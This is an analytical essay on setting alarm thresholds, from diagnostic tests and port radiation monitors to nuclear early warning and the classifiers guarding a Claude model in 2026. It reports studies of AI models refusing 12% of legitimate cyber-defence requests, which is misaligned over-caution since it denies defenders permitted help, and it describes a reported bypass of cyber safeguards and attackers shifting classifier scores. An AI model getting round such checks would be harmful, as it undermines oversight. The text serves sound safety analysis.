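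*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller changes in the performance of a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. Between the scores of December 2019 and those of December 2020, the detection rate fell from 50.2% to 48.0%, the false-alarm rate rose from 8.7% to 8.8%, and precision fell from 15.7% to 14.3%.

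Two features of the study make this result less reassuring. The threshold always flags the top 10% of veterans, and only about 3% have one of the predicted events, so the false-alarm rate could hardly have changed. The researchers also compared one set of scores per year, which leaves out the weeks of sudden change in spring 2020.

Kaiser Permanente Washington now similarly updates its thresholds from recent scores and monitors the share of infections flagged. For adults under 65 without the main risk factors, its leaders chose to flag the top 10%, which caught 27% of hospital admissions and deaths in tests on infections from 2022. Such a threshold keeps the workload steady as long as the number of cases stays steady, but it does not limit the number of misses.

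### Why error rates vary with prevalence

Elkan's correction and the Rogan-Gladen estimator both assume that error rates stay the same when prevalence changes. But in 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests, taken from 92 systematic reviews, tests tended to detect a larger share of ill people where the disease was more common, and also to give false alarms for a larger share of healthy people. Between the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence and the quarter with the highest, the odds of detecting an ill person rose by 47% and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person fell by 53%.

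Changes of this size would raise the running example's detection rate at a threshold of 1.5 from 93.3% to 95.4%, and its false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 13.2%. An operator who expected only prevalence to change would miss fewer cases than predicted but have about twice as many alarms to check.

The pattern holds on average, but many tests do not follow it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) cites an earlier review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a clear link between prevalence and error rates. With each extra percentage point of prevalence, the share of healthy people correctly cleared fell on average by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

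The usual explanation for these differences is that a third factor, such as the mix of patients, affects both prevalence and the test's error rates. Prevalence does not change the error rates by itself. Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate this "spectrum effect", as doctors call it, with a simulated condition like diabetes, which a person has if their true blood sugar is 7 units or more. The test measures blood sugar with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to 7. If everyone's blood sugar rises, more people have the condition, and the test misses a smaller share of them because they are further above 7 on average. It also gives a false alarm to a larger share of the people without the condition, because they are now closer to 7. With the same test throughout, both error rates varied by about 30 percentage points in the simulation.

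Lookalike conditions have a similar effect. A blood marker doctors use to diagnose heart failure also rises in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs, so its false-alarm rate depends on how many patients have those conditions. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* found that COVID-19 detectors appeared more accurate when the negative cases in the test set included patients from before the pandemic. Patients tested in 2020 were harder to classify because doctors already suspected they had COVID-19, and some had typical symptoms without the disease.

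Some of the variation may come from the studies themselves. Suppose the reference test used to decide who is ill wrongly labels 1% of healthy people as ill. At a prevalence of 1%, about half of the people labelled ill are healthy, so a new test that correctly clears them appears to miss about half of all cases. At a prevalence of 50%, only about 1% of the people labelled ill are healthy, so the same test appears to miss far fewer cases.

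These differences can change a decision. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in a practice where about 10% of patients with coughs and colds have one. One study compared obvious hospital cases with patients from an orthopaedic clinic and reported that the test classified 97% of each group correctly. At 10% prevalence, a positive result would then be right 78% of the time. A second study, in the general population, found a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, so a positive result would be right only 50% of the time. The first estimate was too high, even after adjusting for prevalence, because that study's patients were too easy to tell apart.

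Rare catastrophes may not follow the medical pattern, in which higher prevalence comes with fewer misses. An epidemic may bring sicker patients who are easier to recognise, but attackers may be more skilful and harder to recognise when attacks increase. The medical studies also covered much more common conditions, with a typical prevalence of about 12% to 41%.

### Defenders whose requests look like attacks

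In cybersecurity, people may need help most when their requests look most dangerous. Someone defending a network has to study malware and find out how an intruder got in, so their questions to an AI model resemble an attacker's. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so any refusal was a false alarm. Together, three models from 2024 refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

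The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (making it more secure), 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, but none about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement that the user had permission, and 11.6% of requests without one. When the researchers removed these statements and kept the technical content, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models have learned to treat claims of authority as a trick, because attackers also make such claims.

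These models behave like a system that compares a score with a threshold, although they have no visible score. When the researchers predicted refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, they reached an area under the curve of 0.83. Using only the suspicious words and claims of permission, they reached 0.57, little better than guessing. The models therefore seem to react to how closely a request as a whole resembles a harmful one.

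The false-alarm rate can then jump during an attack even if the model stays the same. Suppose a security team normally sends nine requests about logs for every one about malware. With the refusal rates from the competition, the model would refuse 3.4% of them. If an attack made half of the requests about malware, the model would refuse 17%. Each refusal could also do more harm than usual, because the team has less time to rephrase the question. An automated security agent might not try again, which could leave the system exposed.

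The high rates are for tasks that Campbell and colleagues call operationally critical, but these are not always urgent. Hardening a system, for example, is often done in preparation. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), Campbell adds that the models seemed slightly more likely to help when a user described damage already under way, though suspicious words or claims of permission cancelled the effect.

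A competition also only simulates a crisis. The study has no quiet period for comparison, so it does not show that refusals rise during an attack. It also has no requests from real attackers, so it cannot show how many misses the refusals might have prevented. The overall refusal rate is probably an overestimate, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35%. The large gap in refusal rates between malware and log analysis is still good evidence that the false-alarm rate depends on what legitimate users ask for.

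### Setting a new cap with data from the crisis

A guaranteed cap on the miss rate is no longer valid once the true cases change, because the held-out cases came from before the crisis. Guaranteeing a 1% cap again with 95% confidence would take at least 299 new true cases. Transfer learning is meant to reduce that number by combining a few labelled cases from the new situation with many from the old one.

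Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025), in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, developed such a method on the assumption that only the rare class changes. It could help with disguised true cases, but a surge of lookalikes would break the assumption. Later in the year, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, presented a method that allows both classes to change. It applies the Neyman-Pearson rule to many possible classifiers as follows:

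1. Test the classifiers on labelled new cases of both classes. Keep those that meet the cap on one class, with some allowance for sampling error, and whose error on the other class is close to the lowest achievable.
2. Find the strictest cap, no lower than the original one, that at least one of these classifiers meets on the old data. Drop those that exceed it by more than the allowance for sampling error.
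3. If one of the remaining classifiers has close to the lowest error on the other class in both the old and the new data, choose it. Otherwise choose the one that does best on the new data.

The second step matters because a classifier can meet the cap on a small new sample by luck. Old cases that are similar enough to the new ones help identify some of the classifiers that did. If the old cases are misleading, the method does about as well as one that uses only the new data.

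The researchers tested the method on detecting heavy rain, with data from one place as the old situation and data from another as the new one. They used 40 new cases of each class, between 50 and 950 old cases of each class, and a 10% cap on the error rate for one class. When the old data were informative, the method kept that error rate close to 10%. Training on the new cases alone exceeded the cap by more and also had a higher error rate on the other class.

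Even with the most favourable values for its other constants, the theorem behind the method requires more than 21,000 labelled new cases of the capped class for a 10% cap with 95% confidence, and more than 2 million for a 1% cap. The method may work well with far fewer, as it did for rain, but an operator who relied on 40 cases would have only experimental support, without the theorem's guarantee.

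In this work, the cap normally applies to the common class, so it limits false alarms. An operator who wanted to cap misses would need many labelled true cases from the crisis. In the running example's crisis, reviewers who checked 1,000 random cases a day would find about one true case daily, so they would need about 40 days to find 40 and ten months to find 299. Michigan's nurses lost patience with their alerts in less than four weeks. Investigating alarms at a threshold of 1.5 would find 933 true cases a day, but would miss the disguised cases that score below it.

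Unlabelled cases are available immediately, but they may not help much. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019, with a fixed threshold of 10% risk. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Because both errors had increased, moving the threshold could have reduced one only by increasing the other further. A model trained on records up to 2016 plus 1,500 unlabelled recent cases missed about as many cases as one trained on the records alone. These changes built up over years, but at the start of a pandemic, as *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* notes, nobody could foresee how far the data would change, so researchers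 could adjust their models only in retrospect.

Even when 1 case in 1,000 is true during a crisis, a random sample of unlabelled cases is 99.9% harmless, so the operator can measure the new false-alarm rate within a day and raise the threshold to bring it back down. But raising the threshold is dangerous if the operator doesn't know the new miss rate. In the running example, if lookalikes make up a tenth of harmless cases, the operator has to raise the threshold to 2.04 to return the false-alarm rate to 6.7%. This increases the miss rate from 6.7% to 17%, and if the true cases are also disguised, the system misses about half of them.

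## Using several thresholds for responses of different severity

With a single threshold, every case above it gets the same treatment, however high its score. Most systems have milder options than blocking. They can log a case for later review, delay it, send it for a second test or, for an AI model, pass the question to a weaker model. Some also have harsher, irreversible options, such as shooting down an aircraft.

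Each response does a different amount of harm to harmless cases and prevents a different share of the loss from true ones, so each needs its own threshold. To find it, compare the response with the next milder one. Let ΔF be the extra harm the harsher response does to a harmless case, and ΔM the extra loss it prevents if the case is true. The harsher response is worth using when

odds that the case is true ≥ ΔF / ΔM

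The table applies this to the running example at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. The harm figures are invented and use the usual units. A true case that gets no response causes 100,000 units of harm.

| Response | Harm to a harmless case | Share of the loss prevented | Lowest score for this response | Harmless cases a day at or above it | True cases at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.001 | 1% | 0.73 | 232,000 | 99% |
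| Delay | 0.1 | 50% | 0.97 | 167,000 | 98% |
| Block | 1 | 95% | 1.73 | 41,700 | 90% |
| Irreversible response | 1,000 | 100% | 4.80 | 0.8 | 3.6% |

Blocking now starts at 1.73 instead of 1.5 because a delay already prevents half the loss, so blocking adds less. The irreversible response requires a 17% chance that the case is true, while logging requires only a one-in-a-million chance.

If the prevalence rises a hundredfold, all four thresholds should fall by 1.54. If the operator lowers them but the prevalence has not actually risen, the extra logging wastes fewer than 600 units a day. The irreversible response, however, is then applied to about 550 harmless cases a day instead of one, which wastes about 545,000 units. An operator can therefore lower the thresholds for mild responses on weak evidence, but should have much stronger evidence before lowering those for harsh responses.

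### Two tests in series

A common staged design sends every case that fails a first test to a second one, and blocks only the cases that fail both. If the two tests make their errors independently, the false-alarm rates multiply:

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

A true case gets through if either test misses it, so the miss rates nearly add:

miss rate = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

In the running example, a test that misses 1% of true cases has a false-alarm rate of 25%. Two such tests in series miss 2% and falsely block 6%, or about 63,000 cases a day. A single test that misses 2% falsely blocks 17%, or about 172,000.

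These rates leave out the work of running the second test on 250,000 harmless cases a day. If that test is a five-minute check by a person, it needs the same 2,600 people as checking every alarm from the first test. Adding the second test is worthwhile only when it takes far fewer resources than the response it prevents.

Requiring a case to fail both tests also wastes information, because a case that fails one test badly but barely passes the other raises no alarm. An operator who ran both tests on every case and set one threshold on the sum of the scores could miss the same 2% with a false-alarm rate of only 1.4%.

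These results assume that the two tests' scores are independent within each class. If their correlation is 0.5 instead, the series misses 1.9% of true cases and falsely blocks 12% of harmless ones. A single test with that miss rate would falsely block 18%, so the correlation removes about half the benefit of adding the second test. If the correlation is perfect, the second test gives the same result as the first and adds nothing.

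Harmless things that resemble the threat are a common cause of correlated errors. *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?* (Merrick and McLay, 2010) models scanners that look for radioactive material in shipping containers. It assumes that about 3% of containers hold naturally radioactive goods, such as ceramic tiles, and that each scan of such a container has an 80% chance of setting off an alarm, the same as for a real threat. One scan then falsely flags 2.5% of containers. If the errors were independent, requiring alarms from two scans would cut this to 0.06%. In the model it falls only to 2.0%, because the same goods are still in the container for the second scan. Requiring two alarms also raises the miss rate from 20% to 36%.

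Repeating the scan helps only if the scanner can distinguish threats from tiles. If it is equally sensitive to both, the chance of a threat is still about 1.6 in 100 million after five alarms in five scans. If natural sources set off the alarm in only 1% of scans, three alarms in three scans would raise that chance to 0.8%, and five in five would raise it to 98%.

### Radiation monitors at US ports

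US Customs and Border Protection has run a staged system of this kind for more than twenty years. It began installing radiation portal monitors after the attacks of September 2001. Vehicles and containers pass between panels that measure radiation. Any that set off an alarm go to a secondary inspection, where officers typically use a second monitor to confirm the alarm and a handheld device to identify the source.

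The agency has many harmless cases to learn from and almost no true ones. Cat litter, bananas, granite, fertiliser and patients who have recently had radiation treatment all set off the monitors. In 2006, GAO described these "nuisance alarms" as indistinguishable from the alarm that real smuggling would cause. Fewer than 2% of containers cause nuisance alarms, according to GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016). But more than 20 million containers and 100 million vehicles pass through the ports each year, so officers had to deal with hundreds of thousands of these alarms.

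The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) noted that less sensitive monitors may fail to detect certain nuclear materials. The existing threshold was already a compromise. Officials told GAO that it was based on what the monitors could detect, which was lightly shielded material, and not on how well a smuggler could shield material. A monitor could therefore pass its tests and still miss material that a competent smuggler had shielded well. Similarly, a filter can pass a test made of easy synthetic attacks and still miss harder ones.

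The Department of Homeland Security hoped a better detector would avoid the trade-off. From 2005 it developed advanced spectroscopic portals, which identify radioactive material as well as detect it. Each would cost about $822,000 over its lifetime, compared with $308,000 for an ordinary monitor. Congress refused to fund full-scale purchases until the department certified a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". The department's criteria required 80% fewer referrals to secondary inspection when the only source was natural, but only a marginal improvement in detecting weapons-usable material.

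Gene Aloise of GAO told Congress in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (Aloise, 2009) that the results were disappointing. The new monitors performed better than the old ones when shielding was close to the level in the government's threat guidance. Both kinds often detected the material with slightly less shielding and had difficulty with slightly more. The department stopped the first field trial after two weeks because the new monitors sent more vehicles to secondary inspection than the old ones. In a second trial, in July 2009, the new monitors cut these referrals by 69%, short of the required 80%. One monitor also shut down without alerting the officer, who in normal operation would have let unscanned cargo through.

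The second trial also produced too many false alarms for one high-risk nuclear material. These alarms trigger stricter precautions than ordinary ones, so each false alarm was unusually disruptive. The department responded by making the monitors less sensitive to that material. A more disruptive response justifies a higher threshold, but missing this material would also be more harmful, and detecting it better was a main reason for buying the monitors. Computer simulations suggested that the modified monitors would still outperform the old ones. The department had no plans to retest them on real nuclear material, so Aloise considered their remaining advantage uncertain. By 2013 the department had cancelled the programme.

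Recalibrating the existing monitors was much cheaper and worked better. The customs agency began doing this in 2014, using settings that rely less on the total amount of radiation and more on its energy, which differs between materials. Engineers also tuned each monitor to its local background radiation and usual cargo. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) reports that alarms fell by 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings. This eliminated over 230,000 alarms a year and saved 57,000 hours of work, about 15 minutes per alarm.

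The new settings changed what the score measured, so they did not just move the threshold along the same ROC curve. The laboratory that developed the settings says the monitors now detect threats better, while GAO describes their sensitivity to threats as similar. Outsiders can check the fall in alarms but not the miss rate, because the department restricts details of the monitors' capabilities.

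GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) found that later replacements for the monitors were more than three years late and had higher nuisance alarm rates in tests than the monitors already in use. According to the trade publication HSToday, customs officials partly blamed a requirement to detect threats that they considered improbable. In effect, they disagreed with the buyers about how common certain kinds of true case were. Officials said that new machine-learning software on the old monitors had cut nuisance alarms tenfold at one port.

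The misses attracted less attention than the alarms. GAO reported in 2016 that nearly all the monitors were operational, but the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022) pointed out that a monitor can be running without being able to detect a threat. Some ports' written procedures left out the required checks, the monitors could not report their own failures, and the agency had not assessed the wear of its panels since 2018. Because a worn panel detects less radiation, operators in the control booth can mistake its lower readings for a lack of radioactive cargo.

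The department has since dropped a planned second phase of replacements. It has also halted its programme for a modular next generation of monitors, according to HSToday's *DHS CWMD Suspends Radiation Portal Technology Enhancement and Replacement (RAPTER) Program*. Congress then used the 2026 appropriations act to dismantle the office that bought the monitors, as the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* describes, and to move $36 million for large detection systems to the customs agency. The agency that answers the alarms now also chooses the equipment. That should make nuisance alarms harder to ignore, but its officers deal with false alarms every day and may never learn of a missed threat.

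### Planning inspections without an agreed prevalence

Port inspection planners have to choose which tests to use, in what order and with what thresholds. They rarely agree on how likely smuggling is or how much damage a missed weapon would do. *Optimal sequential inspection policies* (Boros, Goldberg and colleagues, 2010) presents a method that works without fixing either number in advance. For every possible budget, it finds the sequence of tests that detects the largest share of dangerous containers.

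Four tests with two outcomes each can form over a billion different decision trees. The algorithm builds policies gradually. At each step, it places one more test in front of policies that are already efficient, then discards any result that another policy beats on both cost and detection. The remaining policies form a curve of the best detection rate for each cost per container. Prevalence hardly affects this curve, because nearly all the money is spent on testing harmless containers.

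Someone still has to choose a point on the curve, and that choice implies how much money detection is worth. Suppose raising the detection rate by one percentage point would cost another $10 million a year. That is worth paying only if smuggling would cause an expected loss of at least $1 billion a year without inspection, for example from one attack a century that does $100 billion of damage.

The curve can also be too optimistic. Boros and colleagues don't count repeats of the same test on a container as new evidence, because a repeat will usually give the same answer. But they assume that different tests are independent, which they admit is less self-evident. A load of tiles could cause false readings on two different radiation sensors, and the real policy would then perform worse than the curve indicates.

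Merrick and McLay instead assigned a value to every input and tested how much their conclusion depended on each. They assumed a 10% chance of one attempt to smuggle radioactive material in a container over ten years, or 1 in 2 billion containers. In their model, a scan costs $6, an inspection costs $600, and a dirty bomb causes $40 billion of damage. Half of the threats that get through lead to an attack.

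On these figures, the expected loss from letting a container through after an alarm is about $320, which is less than the cost of inspecting it. The cheapest policy is therefore not to scan. If inspectors find 90% of threats, scanning every container and inspecting every alarm would cost about $21 per container and prevent about $7 of expected loss. But this policy would break even if smuggling were three times as likely, and the range Merrick and McLay considered plausible extends to ten times the likelihood assumed here.

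### When attackers respond to the threshold

Smugglers choose their route partly by their chance of getting through, so the prevalence depends on the screening, whereas so far we have treated it as fixed but unknown. Merrick and McLay represent this dependence with a multiplier, d, which is how many times more likely smuggling would be if nobody scanned the containers. They then calculate the break-even value of d.

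Using their main figures, the expected cost of not scanning is $10 × d per container and scanning costs $16, so scanning is worthwhile if d is at least 1.6. If an attack did only $10 billion of damage, d would have to be at least 3.4.

The $16 policy is strange because officers scan the containers but never inspect them, even after an alarm. It deters only smugglers who don't know that. If officers inspected every alarm, the total cost would be about $24 per container and d would have to be about 2.4.

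Deterrence also makes the count of true cases misleading. Suppose that in the running example the number of attempts is proportional to the chance of success, and that ten attempts a day remain with the threshold at 1.5. Switching off the detector would raise attempts to about 150 a day and losses to 15 million units a day. An operator who ignored deterrence would expect to lose only 1 million a day. If an operator raises the threshold because attempts have become rare, that may lead to more of them.

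The best threshold in this case is 1.36, slightly lower than before, because reducing misses further also discourages attempts. The change is small because the detector already stops most attempts at a threshold of 1.5. Deterrence mainly affects the value of having a detector at all.

Attempts may not fall so smoothly. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* models smuggling as a game in which the attacker weighs the gain from success against the loss from failure. Its results suggest that inspecting only some containers is unlikely to deter nuclear smuggling unless the defender can also threaten severe retaliation.

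A simplified calculation shows why. An attacker who gains G from success and loses C if caught expects no net gain once the chance of getting caught reaches G/(G + C). If C is a ninth of G, that chance is 90%, so monitors that catch only 80% of threats could not deter the attacker even if every container went through them. They would deter an attacker for whom C was at least a quarter of G.

One of the two approaches requires guessing how much more smuggling there would be without scanning, and the other requires guessing what attackers want and fear. Alarm records from ports can't confirm either guess, because they don't include smugglers who stay away.

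### Nuclear early warning

In the examples so far, a false alarm has done far less harm than a miss. Nuclear early warning is different, because a government that launched its missiles in response to a false alarm would start the war it feared. Elkan's cut-off, F/(F + M), still applies. If a mistaken launch is as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, the cut-off is 50%. Waiting does less harm if enough weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate later. If waiting during a real attack is a hundredth as bad as a mistaken launch, the cut-off is 99%.

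No single warning system can reasonably provide that much certainty about an event that has never happened. The United States therefore responded in stages. Duty officers first compared data in a telephone conference. A more serious warning brought in senior commanders and put some forces on alert, and only the final stage involved the president. The early steps could have low thresholds because officers could reverse them.

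False alarms triggered the lower steps of the ladder several times within a few years. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers established that the satellites and radars had detected no missiles. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty computer chip produced false counts of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The counts kept changing, displays at different command posts showed different numbers, and the sensors again detected no missiles.

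Checking the sensors worked as a second test because the errors had arisen in the computers that processed and passed on the data. A second screen fed by the same faulty computer could have falsely confirmed an attack. The check also had to be fast, because a missile fired from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about half an hour. A customs officer, by contrast, can hold a container until the source of an alarm is clear.

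On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the error. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction. He later said that he had doubted the United States would start a war with so few missiles, that he had not fully trusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

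The political situation made the alarm more believable. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and US-Soviet relations were at one of their lowest points. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at any other moment. If the chance of an attack before the warning is 1 in a million, the warning raises it to 0.1%, which justifies having a technician check the system. If a crisis has already raised that chance to 1 in 1,000, the same warning raises it to 50%.

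Petrov's first reason affected the likelihood ratio, not the prior. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, the ratio in this illustration falls from 1,000 to 10, and the chance of an attack during the crisis is about 1%. If the system had reported only "attack" or "no attack", Petrov would not have seen the small number of missiles that made the warning doubtful.

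The absence of a launch after these four alarms is only weak evidence of safety. Even if the alarms were independent and equally dangerous, this record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of launch as high as 53% per alarm.

The less severe responses also carried some risk. The other side may see bombers start their engines or take off, interpret this as preparation for an attack, and raise its own alert. A more sensitive system at a port discourages the event it is meant to detect, but in a nuclear crisis a low threshold for visible precautions could make an attack more likely. The lowest thresholds should therefore be for precautions the other side can't see.

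## Thresholds in AI safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse

AI developers can respond to an alarm much more mildly than the officers at a missile warning centre. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. When a classifier flags an exchange, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Such a mild response allows a low threshold, but how low it should be depends partly on how many users want help with a weapon, which nobody knows.

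### What the classifiers can score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later version of the model, describes two-stage cyber safeguards. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. The probe escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second classifier, a language model, which decides whether to block the conversation partly based on the probe's result. The probe can have a low threshold because its false alarms use only some computing time.

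Both stages score the content of a conversation, but whether a case is true depends on the user's intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same request, and a classifier given only that request could not tell them apart.

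Anthropic avoids this difficulty by defining the target as content. In its system card, a false positive is a use that the classifier flags but is not intended to block. Virology is among the topics it is intended to block, so when the system diverts a vaccine researcher, Anthropic counts a correct detection even though the case is harmless. This helps explain how Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* can list biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates and also advise professional biologists not to use the model for their research.

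Investigating alarms does not reliably reveal intent. In 2026 Anthropic cut off several researchers whose activity looked close to bioweapons research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon, and Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that its claims of possible weapons use met some scepticism. Unlike a customs officer, who can open a container and see what is inside, an analyst who reads a suspicious conversation often can't tell what the user intends, so auditing a random sample would leave the prevalence of misuse uncertain even with unlimited staff. US intelligence agencies think that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, but this doesn't show how many people use Claude for such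 work.

### The Fable 5 safeguards from June to November 2026

TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that in 2025 Anthropic was aiming its safeguards narrowly at the most harmful misuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said a narrow biology filter might no longer be enough, because well-resourced attackers might want the model's help with high-risk research and models had become better at real scientific tasks.

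An exercise in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 supports the second reason. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without an expert in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. Six teams are too few to measure the effect well. But if the model can replace scarce expertise, missing an attacker does more harm than before, and the best threshold falls even if attackers are no more common.

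Anthropic therefore diverted most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safeguards, which also covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities, fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The biology filter was crude. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was diverted, though Fable 5 soon began answering it normally.

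Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced Fable 5's return on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

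Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 identified in the Amazon report. By its account, then, Anthropic went almost three weeks without its best public model after a miss that did little damage. A developer that expects such reactions to a miss has a reason to set a lower threshold than the direct harm would justify.

The June announcement also explains the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests. The margin also limits the harm from small failures, because a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that is unlikely to be dangerous.

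In the running example, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 adds a margin of one standard deviation. If attackers lower their scores by that amount, the miss rate at 1.5 rises from 6.7% to 31%, and the margin brings it back to 6.7%. The margin also adds about 242,000 false alarms a day. If attackers lowered their scores by four standard deviations, the system would miss 93% of true cases even with the margin.

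In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, created new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Far more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology now reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

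Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards, partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks, and its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The arrangement continued with the next release in November. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 5 as the fallback for flagged biology questions and Opus 4.8 for flagged cyber questions.

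### Fewer alarms can mean three different things

A developer can reduce alarms by raising the threshold, improving the classifier or narrowing what it is meant to catch. Anthropic narrowed it in September by allowing vulnerability searches, so some of the alarms that disappeared had been correct under the old rules. Anthropic describes the change both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions, but these are different quantities because interventions can also follow correct alarms.

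The August update seems to have combined a better classifier with a more permissive boundary. Anthropic says the classifier became better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful ends. Its diagram shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end of the scale. How many more attackers get through depends on how much each change contributed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the launch filter diverted 90% of harmless biology questions and that scores followed the curves of the running example. An 85% cut leaves 13.5%, which is compatible with very different miss rates:

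| What changed | Mean score of true cases | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch filter | 3 | −1.28 | 90% | 0.001% |
| Higher threshold only | 3 | 1.10 | 13.5% | 2.9% |
| Higher threshold, better classifier | 4 | 1.10 | 13.5% | 0.19% |
| Higher threshold, much better classifier | 5.4 | 1.10 | 13.5% | 0.001% |

Raising the threshold alone would multiply the misses by about 3,000. The real effect was probably much smaller, because many of the questions Anthropic released concern symptoms or school biology, and few attackers need a frontier model for those. But the 85% figure would be the same in all three cases.

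The 5% alarm rate at launch also isn't enough to determine how many attackers the system misses. If true cases are rare, the alarm rate is nearly equal to the false-alarm rate. In the running example, where true cases have a mean score of 3, a 5% rate corresponds to a threshold of 1.64 and a miss rate of 9%. At the same alarm rate, the miss rate would be 36% if the mean were 2 and 0.9% if it were 4.

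The alarm rate limits how high precision can be. If a million sessions a day produced 50,000 alarms and ten sessions were true cases, at most one alarm in 5,000 could be right.

### What Anthropic has published about misses

In its August announcement, Anthropic says the retrained biology classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate, so an outsider can't tell whether the classifier now misses one such request in a thousand or one in ten.

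Anthropic has given more detail about cybersecurity. At launch, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks when testers did not try to evade the classifiers. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. A universal jailbreak is one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. A bug bounty produced none in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

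These results are encouraging, but none measures the miss rate for real attackers. The 99% figure from June covers one reported technique. A result of zero failures also means little without the number of attempts, which the launch announcement does not include. By the rule of three, zero failures in 30 independent requests would be compatible with a miss rate as high as about 10%, and zero in 3,000 with one as high as 0.1%. Hours of testing are even harder to convert into a rate, since a long campaign may count as only one trial.

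Independent checks could make up for some of the missing detail. Anthropic says US government researchers tested its old and new cyber safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but outsiders have nothing to compare that judgement with. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside testers a version of the model to assess other risks. The critique concerns how dangerous the model is, which affects how much harm a miss could do. It doesn't address how well the classifier works.

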